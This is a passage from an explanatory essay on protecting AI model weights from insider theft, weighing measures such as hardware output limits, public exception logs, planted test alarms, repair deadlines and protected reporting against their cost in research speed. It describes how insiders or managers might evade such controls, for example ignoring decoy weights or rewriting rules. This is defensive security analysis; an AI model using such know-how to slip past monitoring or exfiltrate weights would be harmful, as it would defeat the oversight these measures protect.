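This measure weakens when the second person stops checking. *Double checking and medication administration errors*, a study that observed 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, distinguishes an independent check from a "primed" one, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second. Someone who hears "it's the usual transfer, can you approve it?" is primed in the same way. Rotating the pairs would help, as would keeping requests rare enough for people to read them. The software must also have no override that lets one person make a change alone.

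### Limits that no executive can waive

A limit built into hardware works even if the operator has stopped believing alarms or does not dare to refuse the boss. RAND gives the example of a cable that can carry only so much data. This limit is much harder to bypass than a setting an administrator can change after one phone call. An executive could still order a faster cable, but somebody would have to install it, and other people would have time to notice.

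The best precedent may be the secret keys that underpin secure connections on the internet. Brundage notes that stealing the most important keys could do billions of dollars of damage, yet companies routinely protect them while people all over the world rely on them. Nevo is more cautious about the comparison. He told AI Frontiers that cryptographers have decades of experience showing that someone can use a key 100 million times without revealing it, but that nobody has a comparable assurance for an AI model connected to the internet.

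Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data, though it called the controls preliminary. To set them up, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This improvement is not evidence that the limits themselves have stopped anyone.

How much an output limit interferes with legitimate use depends on what the model is for. For a two-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 kilobits per second. At four bytes per token, that allows roughly 800 tokens of text per second, enough for eight customers using 100 tokens per second each. No popular chatbot could run from such a site. This helps explain why the experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought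 they did not work and would do severe harm.

Compression could ease the problem. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text compresses much better than weights, so a company could tighten its limits without cutting off as many users. It also proposes that the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which would write the full reply. But even tenfold compression would raise the number of customers in the example only from eight to 80, so strict limits suit a model that a company keeps for its own research better than one it sells to the public.

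Limits on outbound data also become less effective over time. Each new product gives a company a reason to let more data out, and a limit that suits a two-terabyte model is far too high for a 100-gigabyte one. RAND accepts that the approach may fail if much smaller models become dangerous. A company should therefore recalculate its limit for every model, based on the smallest version worth stealing.

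### A public log of exceptions by rank

Exceptions for senior people are easiest to grant when nobody else hears about them. A company could log every exception to a security rule, including how long it lasted, who approved it, and the rank of the person who got it. The company would publish totals for each rank but keep the details private, since a list of current weaknesses would help thieves.

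No company is known to have tried this, so the case for it rests on reasoning. RAND recommends logs that nobody can edit, with the protection built into hardware at the higher security levels. It does not discuss publishing exceptions or show that such logs have prevented a theft. A log of this kind would at least have helped the Pentagon's inspectors, who could not examine Pete Hegseth's office phone arrangement because his staff had already removed it.

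Publishing totals per person would matter because ordinary staff outnumber executives and so will usually have more exceptions overall. Suppose ten executives received five exceptions in a year and 2,000 other employees received 100. That is one for every two executives and one for every 20 other employees, a tenfold difference. Executives might have good reasons, such as more travel, but the company would have to explain them. The figures would also help to settle whether senior people get more exceptions, which nobody has measured well.

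The log would take little work to keep, but it would be embarrassing and easy to evade. People might stop asking for exceptions and break the rule, or managers might rewrite the rule so that the boss no longer needs an exception. An outside auditor could look for both by comparing the log with door and computer records, and by treating any rule change that benefits only a few senior people as an exception.

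### Planted test alarms

Planted alarms are meant to keep people attentive and to measure how often they miss things. Studies of rare targets give them better experimental support than most of the six measures have, but no one has tested whether they would help an analyst catch someone stealing weights.

At SL4, RAND recommends testing whether the network is isolated by placing software beside the weights that keeps trying to copy itself and contact the outside world. A company could also test its guards by having someone try to carry a dummy drive past them. If the guards caught 20 out of 20 attempts, their true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, so the company would have to keep testing for some time before trusting the result.

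Another kind of trap is a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody needs to use. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to open it, so an alert from it is much more likely to be real than one from a monitor that checks every transfer. But many of the experts RAND consulted thought such traps were ineffective. An insider who knows where the real weights are can ignore the fake ones.

Tests take staff time and occasionally cause a needless shutdown. The greater danger is that staff start to assume any strange alert is a test. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue, with bad results. Staff should therefore respond fully to every alert and learn only afterwards whether it was a test. Tests also lose their value when they leak, as they did at Y-12, so very few people should know the schedule.

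### Repair deadlines that stop work

At Y-12, a camera stayed broken for about six months because guards could, on paper, make up for it. A deadline that stops work would mean that staff could not leave a fault unrepaired and carry on as usual. For example, if a camera in the server room was still broken after three days, nobody could enter the room or make new copies of the weights until somebody fixed it, though the public service could keep running.

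RAND recommends something similar for software. At SL3, staff have two days to install critical security updates on their own devices and seven days on systems that serve customers. Any device or system not updated by then loses access. RAND does not report how well this works, and extending it to cameras and locks would be new. The evidence from Y-12 is indirect. Repairs there that had waited for months took about a day once they became urgent.

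Idle researchers and chips are expensive, but the threat of a stoppage should make stoppages rare. If a stoppage costs $1 million a day and a spare camera costs $1,000 (both figures are invented), any sensible manager will keep a spare.

That same pressure gives managers a reason to cheat. They may extend the deadline, reclassify the camera as less important, or report a repair that nobody has tested. Each extension should go into the exception log, and someone who does not depend on the stopped work should confirm the repair.

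### Reporting past the boss

Protected reporting is for employees who see a violation but cannot stop it, as happened to several people around John Deutch at the CIA. Whoever receives the report has to be outside the chain of command and able to investigate. RAND recommends giving employees clear instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior company official is involved.

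RAND also cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. This suggests that a good reporting channel could catch some thieves earlier, but it would do little in the other cases, where apparently nobody noticed anything.

Outside reporting has a mixed record. The case of the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom showed that reporting to an outside body is not enough if that body passes the report straight back to the people it is about.

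False suspicion is probably the most serious harm. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and colleagues might report some of them for little more than their origin. Investigators should ask what a person did, and protect the accused as well as the accuser.

One act of retaliation can stop other employees from using the reporting channel, because they will expect the same treatment. A year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusts the channel. A company could find out which by staging an obvious violation and seeing whether anyone reports it.

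### The price in speed

These six measures would add little work to a researcher's day. The stricter protections in the higher security levels might add a lot, and people disagree about whether they are worth it.

Brundage sets out the case against strong security before disputing it. He uses "security doomer", half jokingly, for someone who thinks that nobody can protect AI from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much. Restricting access to a model leaves fewer people who can improve it. Employees complain even about using a company phone, and may leave for a competitor if the rules become too strict. By his account, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, so none could accept a measure that halved its speed. Requiring government clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

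Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that if top engineers had to move to rural North Dakota, they would go and work at a startup instead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his essay series Situational Awareness that the United States would do better to move at 90% of its current speed and keep its lead than to move at full speed and have everything stolen. He accepts that a 10% slowdown could hurt a company if it were the only one to adopt strong security, so he wants all American companies to adopt it.

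He assumes that without strong security a rival would steal everything, which is the worst case. He also understates the harm of slowing down. A country six months ahead that works 10% more slowly loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If its rival keeps the same pace, the lead is gone in five years. The slowdown is still worthwhile if a theft would probably have erased the lead sooner, so the argument depends on how likely theft is, which nobody has estimated well.

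Brundage would avoid much of this problem by concentrating on the weights of the most capable models and accepting that rivals will learn many of the ideas behind them. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights supports treating weights and ideas differently. It says that keeping such ideas from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication, which would affect far more of a company's researchers than securing weights would.

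He also expects costs to fall if governments help pay for research and companies share their designs. He thinks distillation would not always give thieves the same result, since the imitation may be worse. His aim is to make stealing the weights cost more than training a similar model.

Strict security would still be a heavy burden for some people. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* keeps most experiments outside the areas that hold the weights. Inside those areas, it bans interactive coding, where a researcher writes a few lines, runs them and adjusts, and requires all code to be tested and approved before it runs. That would slow down people who study a model's inner workings, including those trying to make it safer. The draft also says that training one model across several distant sites may become impossible.

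Whether a company can feasibly protect weights from the strongest attackers depends on how the model is used. Gekker and colleagues call this one of the hardest problems in AI security. Yet RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that a company could build an SL5 site with proven technology today, as long as the site only runs finished models and the company accepts limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry. Those limits would suit a government agency that needs a reliable model in a sealed building, but not a company that retrains its model every week and serves millions of people. Brundage's case is therefore strongest for a small number of models that need few connections.

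Timing also affects how disruptive strict security is. Aschenbrenner expects the government to demand it eventually, and thinks a sudden crackdown would slow research much more than gradual change. The SL5 task force wants companies to be able to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. Companies that prepared could put off the most disruptive restrictions until a model justified them. Staff would still need practice beforehand, because a guard who has never stopped a director at the door may not do so when the new rules take effect.
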